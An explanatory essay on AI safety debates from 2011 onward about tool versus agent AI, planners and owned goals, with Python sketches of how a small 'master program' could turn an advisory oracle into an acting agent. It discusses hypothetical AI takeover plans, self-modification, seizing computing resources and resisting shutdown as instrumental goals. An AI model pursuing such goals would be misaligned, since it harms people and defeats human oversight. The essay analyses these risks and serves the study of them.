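# Does the danger of an AI system lie in its planning ability or in having goals of its own?

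## What are a planner, a goal and an agent?

Some writers on AI safety think a system that can plan well for any goal it is given is dangerous even if it has no goals of its own. They argue that a very short program can give the system a goal and then carry out its plan.

The claim developed in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a correspondence between Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky thought that advanced AI could work as an adviser, showing its best plan to a person who would decide whether to follow it. Tallinn replied that adding one small program would turn such a good adviser into a machine that acts. They and later participants in the argument used "goal", "tool" and "agent" in more than one sense, so some of their apparent disagreement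 about danger is about what these words mean.

### Planners and the goals they receive

A planner is a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation and returns a course of action expected to reach the goal. Computer scientists have built planners for more than fifty years. The one that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson wrote at the Stanford Research Institute in 1971 took as input a starting state, a list of possible actions (each with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes) and the state to reach. That last input was the goal, and a user could change it without changing the program.

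The goal has little to do with the rest of the planner. Suppose, for example, that a planner has stored three ways of delivering a parcel.

| Option | Hours | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | £90 |
| Van | 2 | £40 |
| Bicycle | 3 | £10 |

In the programming language Python, the whole planner fits in a few lines:

```
options = [("drone", 1, 90), ("van", 2, 40), ("bicycle", 3, 10)]

def fastest(option):  return option[1]
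def cheapest(option): return option[2]

def plan(goal):
    return min(options, key=goal)
```

The function `plan` scores every option by the goal it is given and returns the option with the lowest score. Given `fastest`, it compares 1, 2 and 3 and returns the drone. Given `cheapest`, the same scoring code compares 90, 40 and 10 and returns the bicycle.

The van loses under both goals but wins under some others. For example, a customer might count each hour of waiting as a cost of *v* pounds. The score is then the price plus *v* times the hours, which is 90 + *v* for the drone, 40 + 2*v* for the van and 10 + 3*v* for the bicycle. The bicycle wins when *v* is below £30, the van between £30 and £50, and the drone above that. One extra line can define this goal for any value of *v*, without changing `plan`.

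Planning competence means how often a planner's plans would succeed if someone carried them out, and over how wide a range of goals. The parcel planner covers a tiny range because it can only handle goals that a person can state in hours and pounds. Within that range, its success depends on the figures in the table. If a closed bridge means that the van actually takes five hours, the plan will fail even though the code runs perfectly. Planning competence therefore depends mostly on knowledge of what each action leads to, and that knowledge is equally useful for kind and cruel goals.

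In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended a more general version of this, the orthogonality thesis: with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The thesis needs an argument for artificial minds in general, but it follows from the design of a planner, which takes its goal as a parameter.

### Supplied goals and owned goals

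`fastest` and `cheapest` are supplied goals. A supplied goal comes from outside the system, through a prompt, a parameter or another program, and applies to one task. After `plan` returns the drone, no part of the program continues to select for speed.

An owned goal is one that the system pursues across tasks, whether or not anyone asks for it. A dispatch program would have one if it favored the delivery firm's own vans on every order, whatever the customer had typed. Somebody at the firm presumably wrote that preference in, so a system can own a goal that someone else gave it. Human goals have a source too. A contributor to the 2012 discussion thread *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* attributed them to evolution, then asked how a machine ordered to pursue a goal differs from one whose programmers built the same goal in. One workable answer is that they differ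 in whether the goal is still in force when the next task arrives.

People in the field disagree about whether a very capable planner needs goals of its own. In the correspondence, Tallinn suspected that even a system built only to answer questions might have an implicit goal, such as making its answers as likely as possible to be true. *Superintelligence 15*, a 2014 reading guide to Bostrom's book on advanced AI, reprints an older passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argues similarly that the system needs goals to choose what to find out and which of countless possible answers to give. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe such a program as "wanting" anything.

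The parcel planner partly supports both sides. Each run aims at the lowest score, so the planner has a goal in a minimal sense, but that goal disappears when the run ends. It is much harder to say whether the same is true of a planner that must do weeks of research before it can answer, and the toy case doesn't help answer that question.

### Advisers and agents

So far the parcel planner only returns an option. What happens next depends on one more line, and there are two obvious candidates:

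```
print(plan(cheapest))
book(plan(cheapest))
```

With the first line, the program is an adviser. It displays "bicycle" on a screen, and a person may act on that or ignore it. With the second, it is an agent, meaning a system that carries out the actions it selects. Conversion is the step from adviser to agent, in which someone adds code that supplies a goal and executes the output. Here that takes a single changed word, although `book` relies on things not shown in the line, such as an account with a courier, a means of payment and an available cyclist.

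Karnofsky made the same distinction in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Both of his systems first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. His "tool" then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate results and the next-best actions, while his "agent" executes the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. He observed that some software can work either way. IBM's Watson answered aloud as a contestant on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also list its candidate answers with a score beside each.

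Tool AI is Karnofsky's term for an AI that works out the best action and displays it for a person to use or discard. It resembles an older idea, the oracle, which is an AI limited to answering questions. Karnofsky wanted to keep the two apart because the discussions of oracles he had seen described a hostile agent locked in a box, with drives that its keepers had to hold in check. A tool, as he conceived it, has no such drives. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) still classed the proposal as a "planning Oracle". According to *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle may be either a tool without agency or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. On that usage, a tool AI is an oracle that answers with plans and has no goal of its own behind them.

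Oracles also appear in a classification by Bostrom, which Tallinn sent to Karnofsky in an email of 25 May 2011, before the book containing it was published. Oracles answer questions, genies fulfil wishes, and sovereigns have an open-ended mandate to operate in the world. *Superintelligence 15* adds that a genie carries out one high-level command and then waits for another. In the parcel example, the program that prints is an oracle, and the program that books one delivery on request is a genie. A program with standing orders to keep a shop stocked, which decides for itself what to order and when, would be a small-scale sovereign. Its goal counts as owned because the goal persists after each delivery.

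According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each class could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in what they can ultimately do. Tallinn raised the same point when he asked Karnofsky whether it would be "rather trivial" to extend his adviser into a genie or a sovereign. Karnofsky replied, "Probably though not definitely".

Many people call a system an agent only if it has goals of its own, which was the first definition offered in the 2012 thread. The booking program is still a tool under that definition, because its goal came from a customer, but it is an agent under Karnofsky's, because it makes the booking itself. Whether a system acts and whether it has goals of its own are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible. Even a system that only gives advice can have a goal of its own. For example, the dispatch program could favour the firm's vans purely through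 what it prints.

### Where language models fit

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, fits the definition of a planner even though it has no table of options and no line of code that picks a minimum. When a person asks it how to get a parcel across town as cheaply as possible, the prompt supplies the goal and a description of the situation, and the model writes out the steps. Its competence lies in its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training.

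Varoquaux (2025), in *AI agents that use tools*, contrasts AI agents with ordinary programming, where a person has to specify every step. Agents take a goal and produce the steps themselves. The hard part is breaking a task into sub-tasks, which he calls planning. Agents learn this by trial and error. Developers set many tasks, the system tries sequences of sub-tasks, and training reinforces the sequences that succeed. The system thus practices reaching whatever goal it is given, which is close to what planning competence means.

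In a plain chat window, a language model's plan is only displayed as text. A scaffold is a program around the model that feeds it input, runs the actions it chooses and returns the results. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but that inside a larger system the model develops a plan for an objective a user has stated in ordinary language, and the system implements it automatically, with updates as feedback arrives. The parcel program plans once and stops, whereas a scaffold can tell the model that the bicycle courier has cancelled, and the model can then write a new plan.

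The same model can thus be an adviser in one product and the planning part of an agent in another. People have been slow to agree on what "agent" means. In September 2025, the programmer Simon Willison remarked that the term might finally have a definition shared widely enough to make it useful jargon (Willison, 2025).

The parcel planner is easier to check than a language model. Anyone can read its code and confirm that it keeps no goal from one run to the next. Reading a language model's parameters can't confirm this, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a given model has goals of its own.

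### Three sources of harm

Someone may supply a harmful goal on purpose, and the system can then cause harm without malfunctioning. This was Karnofsky's main worry about his own proposal. He told Tallinn that a superhuman adviser would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever they wanted, and he feared that someone might use it to take control of the world.

A harmless goal may also do damage because someone specified it badly. If we add a fourth option to the parcel planner, leaving the parcel on the pavement outside for £0, `cheapest` will return it every time. The customer meant the cheapest way of getting the parcel to its address, but the code doesn't include that condition, and nobody needed it when the list had only three sensible options. A planner that searches a wider range of options will run into more gaps like this. *Tools versus agents* (Armstrong,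 2012) gives a large-scale example, in which people ask a superintelligent AI to prevent human suffering and a plan to kill everyone ranks near the top.

An adviser offers some protection here, because a person can read "leave it on the pavement" and decline, but the protection has limits. Yudkowsky borrows an example from a commenter in which a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system reports that death is certain and near, the patient despairs and commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The report alone caused the harm, without anyone converting the system into an agent. The example works only if the scoring counts what the reader does after seeing the report. Scoring only the plans themselves would not favor such an answer.

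Finally, the system may pursue a goal of its own, against the wishes of the person using it. The firm's dispatch program that favors vans is a minor example. A more serious case is a highly competent planner with an owned goal that conflicts with what people want. Guaranteeing that a planner has no owned goals would remove this danger but not deliberate misuse or bad specification, so the claim about planners does not depend on machines wanting anything.

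Instrumental goals somewhat blur the distinction between planning and having goals of one's own. An instrumental goal is something, such as money, access or staying switched on, that a system pursues because it helps with many other goals. The idea goes back at least to 2008, when, according to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), Stephen Omohundro described self-protection as a "drive" of goal-directed systems. Bostrom gave it its usual form, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue similar intermediate ones. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) separates two claims that often share that name. The first is that certain goals are useful for a wide range of ends, and the second is that rational agents are therefore likely to pursue them by default. Moving from the first to the second requires evidence.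 Neither claim requires a system to have goals of its own. In its instructions to an automated judge, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) defines the behaviour as pursuing unrequested intermediate goals in service of the system's assigned goal. In an adviser, such a goal appears as a step in the printed plan, where a careful reader might strike it out, whereas an agent carries out the step itself. An agent assigned to deliver a parcel could resist being switched off until the parcel arrives and still have no goal that lasts beyond the delivery.

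## What did Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky argue in 2011 and 2012?

People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate a charity called the Singularity Institute, so in May 2011 Karnofsky spoke to Tallinn by phone to find out whether its research was likely to be useful. Much of that research concerned "Friendly AI", the attempt to design a very capable machine whose own goals fit with what people want. Karnofsky thought this work would be largely irrelevant if the first such machine only gave advice. The two men were therefore discussing whether the Institute deserved donations as well as how AI planners would behave, and some of the emails are hard to follow without this context.

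### The phone call and the master program

In the call of 10 May, as Karnofsky and Tallinn later edited it, Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could simply report its results. Tallinn's first objection was that the calculation itself could be dangerous, even if nobody converted the machine into an agent. A powerful system might, for example, turn the entire planet into computing hardware to produce or check its answer. He thought such side effects would be especially hard to rule out if the system could rewrite its own source code.

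Two days later, Karnofsky compared prediction to arithmetic. Computers surpassed people at arithmetic almost as soon as people worked out how to program them to do it, and they did so by running a procedure that people already understood. He argued that if researchers came to understand prediction equally well, they could write a program for it too, and that program would not need to rewrite itself or acquire more hardware. Tallinn admitted that he hadn't considered this scenario.

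On 13 May Tallinn replied with three possibilities. If the oracle can't predict what changes to its own code and hardware would do, it isn't really more powerful than its creators, so there is no sudden leap in ability to worry about. If it can predict their effects and makes the changes, it may improve itself repeatedly. Or it may be able to improve itself, but a protective mechanism prevents it. He thought this third situation was unstable, because someone could, knowingly or through a bug, connect the oracle to a "trivial 'master' program" with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for the data packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

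The oracle in this example has no goal involving oxygen. The master program contains that goal and sends the packets, but it couldn't find any useful packets by itself.

Karnofsky replied that his system wouldn't need a protective mechanism. He sketched the system in two lines, one passing some data and a hypothetical action to a prediction function and the other printing the result. He granted that the system would still be very dangerous because it would serve any user. Tallinn accepted the correction and restated his argument on 15 May. He now allowed that the oracle might refrain "for whatever reason", including simply having no drive to improve itself, but argued that a master program would still turn it into a powerful optimiser. The program could request improvements to the oracle's code and install them, or it could request the packets.

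The revision makes the argument much more general, because the system may now have no tendency to act at all. In the first version, a mechanism was restraining a system that might otherwise have acted, so the danger could seem to come from something already inside the system.

It is less clear that the master program would be trivial. Karnofsky's two-line system predicts the result of an action but doesn't choose one, so a master program attached to it would have to think of packets and compare them:

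```
while True:
    best = min(candidate_packets, key=predicted_oxygen)
    send(best)
```

Here `predicted_oxygen` runs the prediction function and reads off one number. The problem is in `candidate_packets`. A standard network packet can carry up to 1,500 bytes, and the number of ways to fill it has more than 3,600 digits, so no computer could score them all. Either the oracle or the master program has to search intelligently, and if the master program does, it is no longer trivial. Tallinn avoided this problem by having his program request the best packets, which assumes an oracle that already plans. Karnofsky described such an oracle on 18 May.

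### The "Google Maps AGI", function by function

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Karnofsky called his version the "Google Maps AGI" because he imagined people using it like a route planner. The user states a goal, receives instructions, changes a constraint and asks again. Tallinn objected that almost any AI contains parts that maximise something, so Karnofsky wrote out the program he had in mind. Translated into Python, with shorter names, it looks like this:

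```
score = build_score(read_request())
best, best_score = None, float("-inf")

for action in possible_actions:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    if score(outcome) > best_score:
        best, best_score = action, score(outcome)

report(best)
```

This works like the parcel planner on a vast scale, except that it picks the option with the highest score. `read_request` takes in what the user types, and `build_score` turns it into a way of scoring outcomes, so the goal comes from the user. Karnofsky thought that turning the request into a score needed only human-level skill at understanding what a speaker wants.

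The program then goes through `possible_actions`, using `data`, which contains more information than any person could process. Both are fixed in advance, so the program can't gather more data. For each action, `predict` works out what would happen. Karnofsky imagined it as the human method of turning data into predictions, running on much better hardware. He thought it was the only function that had to do more than existing people and computers could. The loop scores each predicted outcome and keeps the best action so far. Finally, `report` breaks the best action into parts and displays what would probably happen at different times and under different conditions.

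Karnofsky asked Tallinn which function worried him, and Tallinn chose `predict`. Tallinn had already proposed that anyone who thinks their oracle is safe should imagine asking it something extremely hard, such as whether P equals NP (a famous open problem in computer science), and explain what would stop the computation from having harmful side effects. By late June the two men had agreed to treat the system as a full AGI, and Tallinn complained that this made `predict` "a rug" with every potential problem swept under it.

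Karnofsky answered that a computer has to be able to estimate an action's consequences without performing it, as people safely do in their heads, or it couldn't compare several actions. He is right about the program as he wrote it, since a function that takes an action and some data and returns a prediction doesn't touch the outside world. But his sketch specifies what `predict` must achieve, not how. Neither of them had a working version to examine, and if one turned out to need experiments, rented computers or programs it wrote itself, it would no longer be the self-contained formula Karnofsky described.

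The new design, however, strengthened Tallinn's original argument. It accepts a goal and does its own searching, so a master program now only has to fill in the request and use the result, `best`.

### The main loop and Tallinn's dilemma

This point underlies Tallinn's question of 25 May about extending the adviser into a genie or a sovereign by adding a "main loop". Karnofsky gave a guarded yes. He questioned how much a program could accomplish by sending packets, but he didn't dispute the programming.

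Tallinn also asked whether groups with competing systems would each be under pressure not to let their own sit idle while waiting for a person. Karnofsky agreed that there would be pressure, especially to sabotage rivals, but he expected the first reckless owner to win without needing a machine that acted alone. If he were greedy and had such a system, he said, he would ask it for a plan to take control of the world and decide for himself whether to use it. The last thing he would want would be to let the system act on its own, particularly if he had read the Institute's warnings.

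If Karnofsky did try to improve the system, he would run a loop that modifies the prediction function, calculates a plan for taking over the world and checks whether the plan is fast and certain enough. If it is, the loop ends and displays the plan. Otherwise, it modifies the function again. Karnofsky offered this as a way of keeping a person in charge, and a person does make the final decision. However, the loop installs each new version of the predictor without anyone's approval, so the system is already an agent for that one kind of action.

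On 26 May, Tallinn argued that the Google Maps AGI was one of two things. It might be a narrow AI, safe only because it was well below human level at something crucial, such as programming or predicting people. Otherwise it was really an oracle, which seemed safe because he and Karnofsky were picturing it at work in a narrow domain.

He suspected the first. Karnofsky had suggested that the system might be able to design superweapons and cure every disease yet be unable to improve its own predictor, because the human method it copied had taken evolution millions of years of trial and error to produce. Tallinn wasn't convinced. He argued that human thought is probably far from optimal because it evolved recently, and because evolution selected for the survival of genes rather than for clear thinking and had to build brains from unsuitable materials.

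Karnofsky rejected the dilemma. On 15 June he wrote that the system needn't be narrow, because asking it to improve itself might be less productive than asking it directly for whatever the owner wanted. He also argued that even if the system could usefully reprogram itself, an owner could choose not to let it. Tallinn conceded the point about the definition and agreed to assume a system that beats the best human teams at every intellectual task, including programming.

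That leaves only the second half of the dilemma, which by then amounts to the claim that the system is a very good oracle. Tallinn then argued that reprogramming itself would "clearly occur to it" as an instrumental goal. Karnofsky replied that he saw no function in his code that might rewrite the system or build another, so the system could suggest such things but not do them. Karnofsky had the stronger argument here, because Tallinn was assuming a system that acts on its own ideas, which the design leaves out. Tallinn's argument of 15 May didn't need that assumption, because a person who attaches a master program supplies both the goal and the ability to act on it.

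### The closing probabilities

On 24 June, Tallinn tried to sum up Karnofsky's view. Leaving aside wars, asteroids and other disasters, he wrote, Karnofsky thought it at least 99% likely that the first AGI would be a Google Maps AGI, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the probability of all three being true below 10% because of the number of "ands" alone, and probably below 1% after considering other evidence.

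The 99% is therefore Tallinn's paraphrase. Karnofsky replied that it wasn't exactly his position but might be close enough for the time being.

The beliefs behind these numbers may have differed less than the numbers do. If the three conditions are independent and equally likely, each needs a probability of about 99.7% for all three to reach 99%. At 46% each, the combined probability is just under 10%, which matches Tallinn's first figure, and at 21% each it is just under 1%.

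The figures also give little information about conversion. Only the third condition concerns what people would do with the system, and it covers just one use, building another kind of AGI. Neither man estimated how likely someone was to attach a master program with some other goal.

Karnofsky then clarified that he thought the most likely outcome was that narrower AI systems would make the Institute's work obsolete before anyone built an AGI. He saw another strong possibility that the whole framework was wrong and the conversation would look silly in fifty years. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, had raised a similar doubt on the phone call. Karnofsky gave most of the remaining probability to the Google Maps AGI. He also observed that any prediction can be rephrased as a long list of conditions, and that Tallinn's preferred scenario looked to him like such a list. By then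 he thought they disagreed mostly about philosophy and how people would use such a system, and much less about computer science.

### Objection 2

Karnofsky made the argument public on 11 May 2012, in a post explaining why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the Singularity Institute. His first objection was that an AGI built to pursue a supposedly friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the design. He argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that people would be releasing the AGI based on an untested theory.

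Karnofsky's Objection 2 was that the Institute had neglected a safer option. He argued that a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation, so programmers can build a tool instead of an agent wherever that calculation is a separate step. He believed it was a separate step in most or all modern software. He also suspected, without great confidence, that this separation is inherent to intelligence, because intelligence involves considering and scoring possible actions before taking any of them.

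In the Python version of Karnofsky's 2011 design, the last line can be `report(best)` or `execute(best)`. Karnofsky offered this separability as a safety feature, because a programmer can take a design for an agent and replace the line that executes with one that reports. But if the planner is separate from the line that uses its result, anyone who controls the program can also make the reverse change. Programmers couldn't easily do this to a system whose planning and acting were inseparable, though they also couldn't run that system as a tool.

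As with `book`, the edit is one line long only if `execute` already exists, and implementing `execute` for an ambitious plan could take a great deal of work.

Karnofsky seems to have expected people to turn tools into agents eventually. He claimed that one advantage of a tool was that researchers could use it to test any goal they might later "plug into an 'agent'". He argued that developers should study the displayed plans first and let the system act only once they have good evidence that it works as intended. That is sensible advice for a careful developer, but it doesn't address Tallinn's master program, which a careless or malicious person could attach at any point.

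He also answered three objections he had often heard. One was that an AGI would have to come from a program rewriting itself, and would therefore be an agent. He responded that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool.

Others had told him that a planner would need to collect data, which is itself a kind of action. He proposed keeping the data fixed, perhaps with a short list of safe actions such as queries to a Google service. If more data would help, the tool could display what to collect and why. Developers could later drop some of the human checks, one type of data collection at a time, after seeing that type work as intended. The tool would gradually become an agent for data collection before it became one for anything else.

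The last reply was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky thought anyone reckless enough to do this would also ignore Friendly AI research, so he saw security as the remedy.

### Yudkowsky's reply

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, published a few weeks later, Yudkowsky didn't take up the master program. He looked inside the planner and argued that it would be very hard to build safely even if it only ever displayed its plans. The point about a trivial program is Tallinn's, and Yudkowsky's argument would lose nothing if nobody ever wrote one. He did, however, reject something that Tallinn had more or less let pass, the idea that Friendly AI research would be no use for a Google Maps AGI. He thought that planning oracles and agents would look much more alike on the inside than on the outside, since both have to model the world and locate the user within that model.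 (He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of software as something that normally advises people.)

Yudkowsky began with the loop over all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. He said he would start with A* search, a standard method that extends the most promising partial route first, judging each by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. A faster variant gives extra weight to the estimate, but it may miss the best route. If the weight is 1.5 and the estimate never exceeds the true distance left, the route it returns can be up to 1.5 times as long as the best one.

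The plan therefore depends on the search method as well as the goal, so even a user who states the goal perfectly can't tell from it alone what kind of plan the planner will return. The parcel planner had only three options, so it was certain to find the best one. Yudkowsky expected a general planner to find, at most, a good answer among those its methods made easy to invent. This limit doesn't make Tallinn's example less worrying, because a plan can fall well short of the best one and still work.

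Yudkowsky's second example was the Rubik's Cube, where prediction is easy because anyone can work out exactly where a sequence of turns will lead. Yet by his account, it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that can solve any position in 20 or fewer. People achieved this through mathematical research and by writing programs that work quite differently from human thought. Yudkowsky concluded that a planner couldn't improve on humanity's best solutions just by running the human method of prediction on better hardware, and that it would have to do original computer science and write its own code.

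Eli, who commented on the reply some years later, asked whether this was true and thought the argument might depend on it. The claim is doubtful for planners in general. The cube program finds solutions that no unaided person could, without doing any research. In 1996 an automated theorem prover proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for some sixty years, and it didn't write new code for itself either. But people built those programs for narrow classes of problem. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more plausible for a planner that has to handle any goal, because nobody can write a specialised program for every problem in advance.

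He then listed four parts of the design that were still "magical", meaning nobody had explained how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a plan without trying every action, and explaining the plan. In the Python version, these are `build_score`, `predict`, the `for` loop and `report`. Karnofsky had thought that only `predict` required anything beyond existing abilities.

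`report` matters most for safety, because the tool's advantage depends on a person being able to judge the plan. Yudkowsky doubted that people could. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations of the game. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people can't confirm for themselves that the protein will fold as predicted.

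How serious this is depends on the plan. A short solution to a Rubik's Cube is very hard to find, but anyone can check it by making the moves. A laboratory could make the protein and test it on cells. Checking is much harder when people can't try a small part of the plan first, or when its steps look harmless. *Tools versus agents* points out that a plan to kill everyone would probably not be labelled as one. The tool might instead recommend implementing an algorithm, funding a research lab and emailing a politician.

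Yudkowsky answered the proposal to require plans that people can understand with the case of a patient who reads that he will die and then kills himself. The report is presented as 99.999% reliable, and in a sense it is, because the patient's reaction makes it come true, so rewarding the planner for accuracy wouldn't rule out such a report. If developers instead reward good outcomes for the patient, a false report might score best whenever it leads him to do something beneficial. If they reward his happiness, the highest-scoring report might be one that persuades him to take drugs. Yudkowsky was showing that somebody still has to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a scoring rule, though he didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

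### Karnofsky's answer in the comments

Karnofsky responded in the comments on *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* with a more precise proposal, based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Yudkowsky had cited AIXI as a design that would kill its users and seize control of its own reward.

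Karnofsky imagined someone who had a workable approximation of AIXI. They could have it compute the best policy, print that policy in readable form and answer questions about its effects, with no code for carrying it out. They would adjust the program until the policy looked safe and then implement it by other means. After enough successful rounds, he wrote, "more automation may be called for", so a system that starts as a tool may end up as an agent, as in Objection 2.

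Karnofsky's proposal also contains an answer to the case of the patient. He specified that a fixed procedure with no goal of its own would do the printing and answer the questions. Such a procedure doesn't choose words for their effect on the reader, so it would not tend to favour a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Yudkowsky replied that a fixed procedure would have nothing readable to print. AIXI predicts with an enormous collection of programs whose only common feature is that they output the next piece of sensory data. One might represent the world as atoms and another as something no human has thought of. AIXI's plans are bare motor commands. Because the programs share no representation of the world, people can give AIXI goals about its own sensory input but not about the outside world. Yudkowsky allowed that someone might build a superhuman planner whose thoughts could be translated without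 reasoning about what the reader would understand, but he expected this to be hard.

He also objected that the question-and-answer tool would have to know what people value in order to decide which of a plan's effects to tell the user about. If one of two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house would destroy her music collection, the tool would have to judge whether that mattered enough to mention. If it reported every effect, the list would be too long to read.

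Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very difficult in the abstract, but he thought that software developers had solved them many times. He couldn't make sense of the internal calculations of Google Maps, for example, yet he could see from its route map what it predicted and roughly why. He asked why this should stop being possible with AGI. Yudkowsky objected to arguing from Google Maps, which is far simpler than a human brain. He said that even the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, was a blend of 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to tell why it made any particular prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good ways of finding out, and neither persuaded the other.

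Another commenter thought Yudkowsky's whole approach was invalid because he had dismissed the vast range of possible AIs Karnofsky described over the few that would be dangerous. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's argument applied only to tools that outperform all of humanity, which Google Maps clearly doesn't. Someone else asked how anyone could know that only a few of the possible AIs would be dangerous.

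The criticism refutes the claim that tools as such are unsafe, since Google Maps is a safe tool. It helps Karnofsky less, because he was proposing a tool far more capable than Google Maps. A third commenter noted a large gap between a tool that is powerful enough to be interesting and one that is superhuman in Yudkowsky's sense. Yudkowsky's main examples are of the superhuman kind. Tallinn's master program could work with a planner inside it, if the planner was good enough at pursuing the one goal it was given.

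## How has the claim been restated since 2012?

Tallinn's argument depends on a planner that can search on its own and a person willing to connect it to a master program. Later writers mostly agreed with him that an adviser could be dangerous, but several dropped the master program and gave a different reason. Two people who say that tool AI is unsafe may therefore be making different claims.

### Trouble during the search

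Bostrom discussed tool AI in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the main passages. Bostrom imagines a programmer who writes a formal test for success and leaves the software to find something that passes it. If the problem is hard enough, the software may also have to plan its own search, deciding where to look first, what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom worries that this plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt the work. If the software then acts on the plan, the result could be catastrophic.

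In this version, nobody converts the tool into an agent. The argument is closer to Tallinn's objection on the phone, that the calculation itself could have terrible side effects, than to the master program. It also adds the premise that the search can act on the world in some way. That is true of a program that can rent servers to speed up its search, but not of Karnofsky's loop, which scores a fixed set of actions using fixed data.

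Bostrom doubted that narrow software could do everything people would want from AI. He argued that there are too many tasks, and that they change too quickly, for programmers to write a special program for each, so people will want software that can learn new tasks by itself. He concluded that if powerful search may produce agent-like behaviour by accident, it would be better to build an agent on purpose, because the programmers could then see more easily which criteria determine what it does. That advice assumes the programmers can choose good criteria, and Karnofsky had expected an attempt to build such an agent to end in disaster.

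Bostrom also shared Karnofsky's fear of misuse. Even an oracle that worked exactly as intended could give its operator a decisive advantage over everyone else. He suggested that its builders might make it refuse to answer when it predicts that doing so would be catastrophic. This oracle would no longer plan for every goal it receives, so it might not give Tallinn's oxygen program any packets.

*Tools want to become agents* begins with the plan instead of the search. If someone asks a tool for the best plan that stays within its owner's money, energy and influence, that plan will probably use the tool itself, because the tool is one of the owner's resources and possibly the most effective one. A plan for running a delivery firm, for example, might include letting the tool book the couriers. The owner still has to accept the plan and carry out that step. The "want" in the title is figurative,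 because the argument doesn't require the tool to prefer anything.

### Competition from agents

Gwern argues that tools would lose to agents even if people could build them, because agents would be both more useful and more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that as a planner improves, its owner gains more from letting it act without a person approving each action. Suppose this person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision. Faster software alone can never make the system more than twice as fast. If the software becomes ten times as fast, each decision takes 55% as long as before, and the person now accounts for 91% of that time. Removing the person would then make the system 11 times as fast.

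People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players picked among moves the computer suggested. By around 2007, wins increasingly came from human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. He grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

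The other half is about learning. Suppose a program has to find, to within one degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a component fails. If it only receives results from tests at random temperatures, it will need roughly a thousand of them. If it can choose each test, it can try 500 first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and finish after about ten, because ten halvings divide the range by 1,024. In toy problems like this one, the number of tests needed to reduce the error to ε grows with 1/ε when the tests are random, but only with log(1/ε) when the program chooses them.

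Gwern cites AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a real example. It learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent should never be worse than the best tool, since an agent can always choose to do nothing except report. He says this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and that it looks far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile.

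However, he uses "action" very broadly. He includes a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, even though that choice affects nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo played against itself on simulated boards, and the finished program could simply display its chosen move to a person. At most, the learning argument shows that the best planners will have practised acting during training. He still needs the economic argument to show that users must let them act afterwards.

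In a footnote, Gwern also questions whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example, is really a tool. He says Google is doubtless testing changes on users and keeping those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. Drivers follow the directions, which changes conditions on the roads, and their phones send back the results. He therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". It seems more natural to say that the company pursues revenue through a product that includes a route planner. His point still matters for safety, because a system that only gives advice can have large effects if millions of people follow it.

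Neither half of his argument depends on a planner being easy to convert, since competition could make the conversion worthwhile even if it took years of work. His reading list also includes an opposing view, Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he summarizes as arguing that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

### The one line

Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, returned to planners in September 2021 in an online chat moderated by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. Ngo proposed a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan, but considers only hypothetical situations. He thought producing plans that would work was different from trying to achieve something in the real world.

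Two changes separate Ngo's system from an agent:

```
plan(goal, imagined_situation)
plan(goal, real_situation)
execute(plan(goal, real_situation))
```

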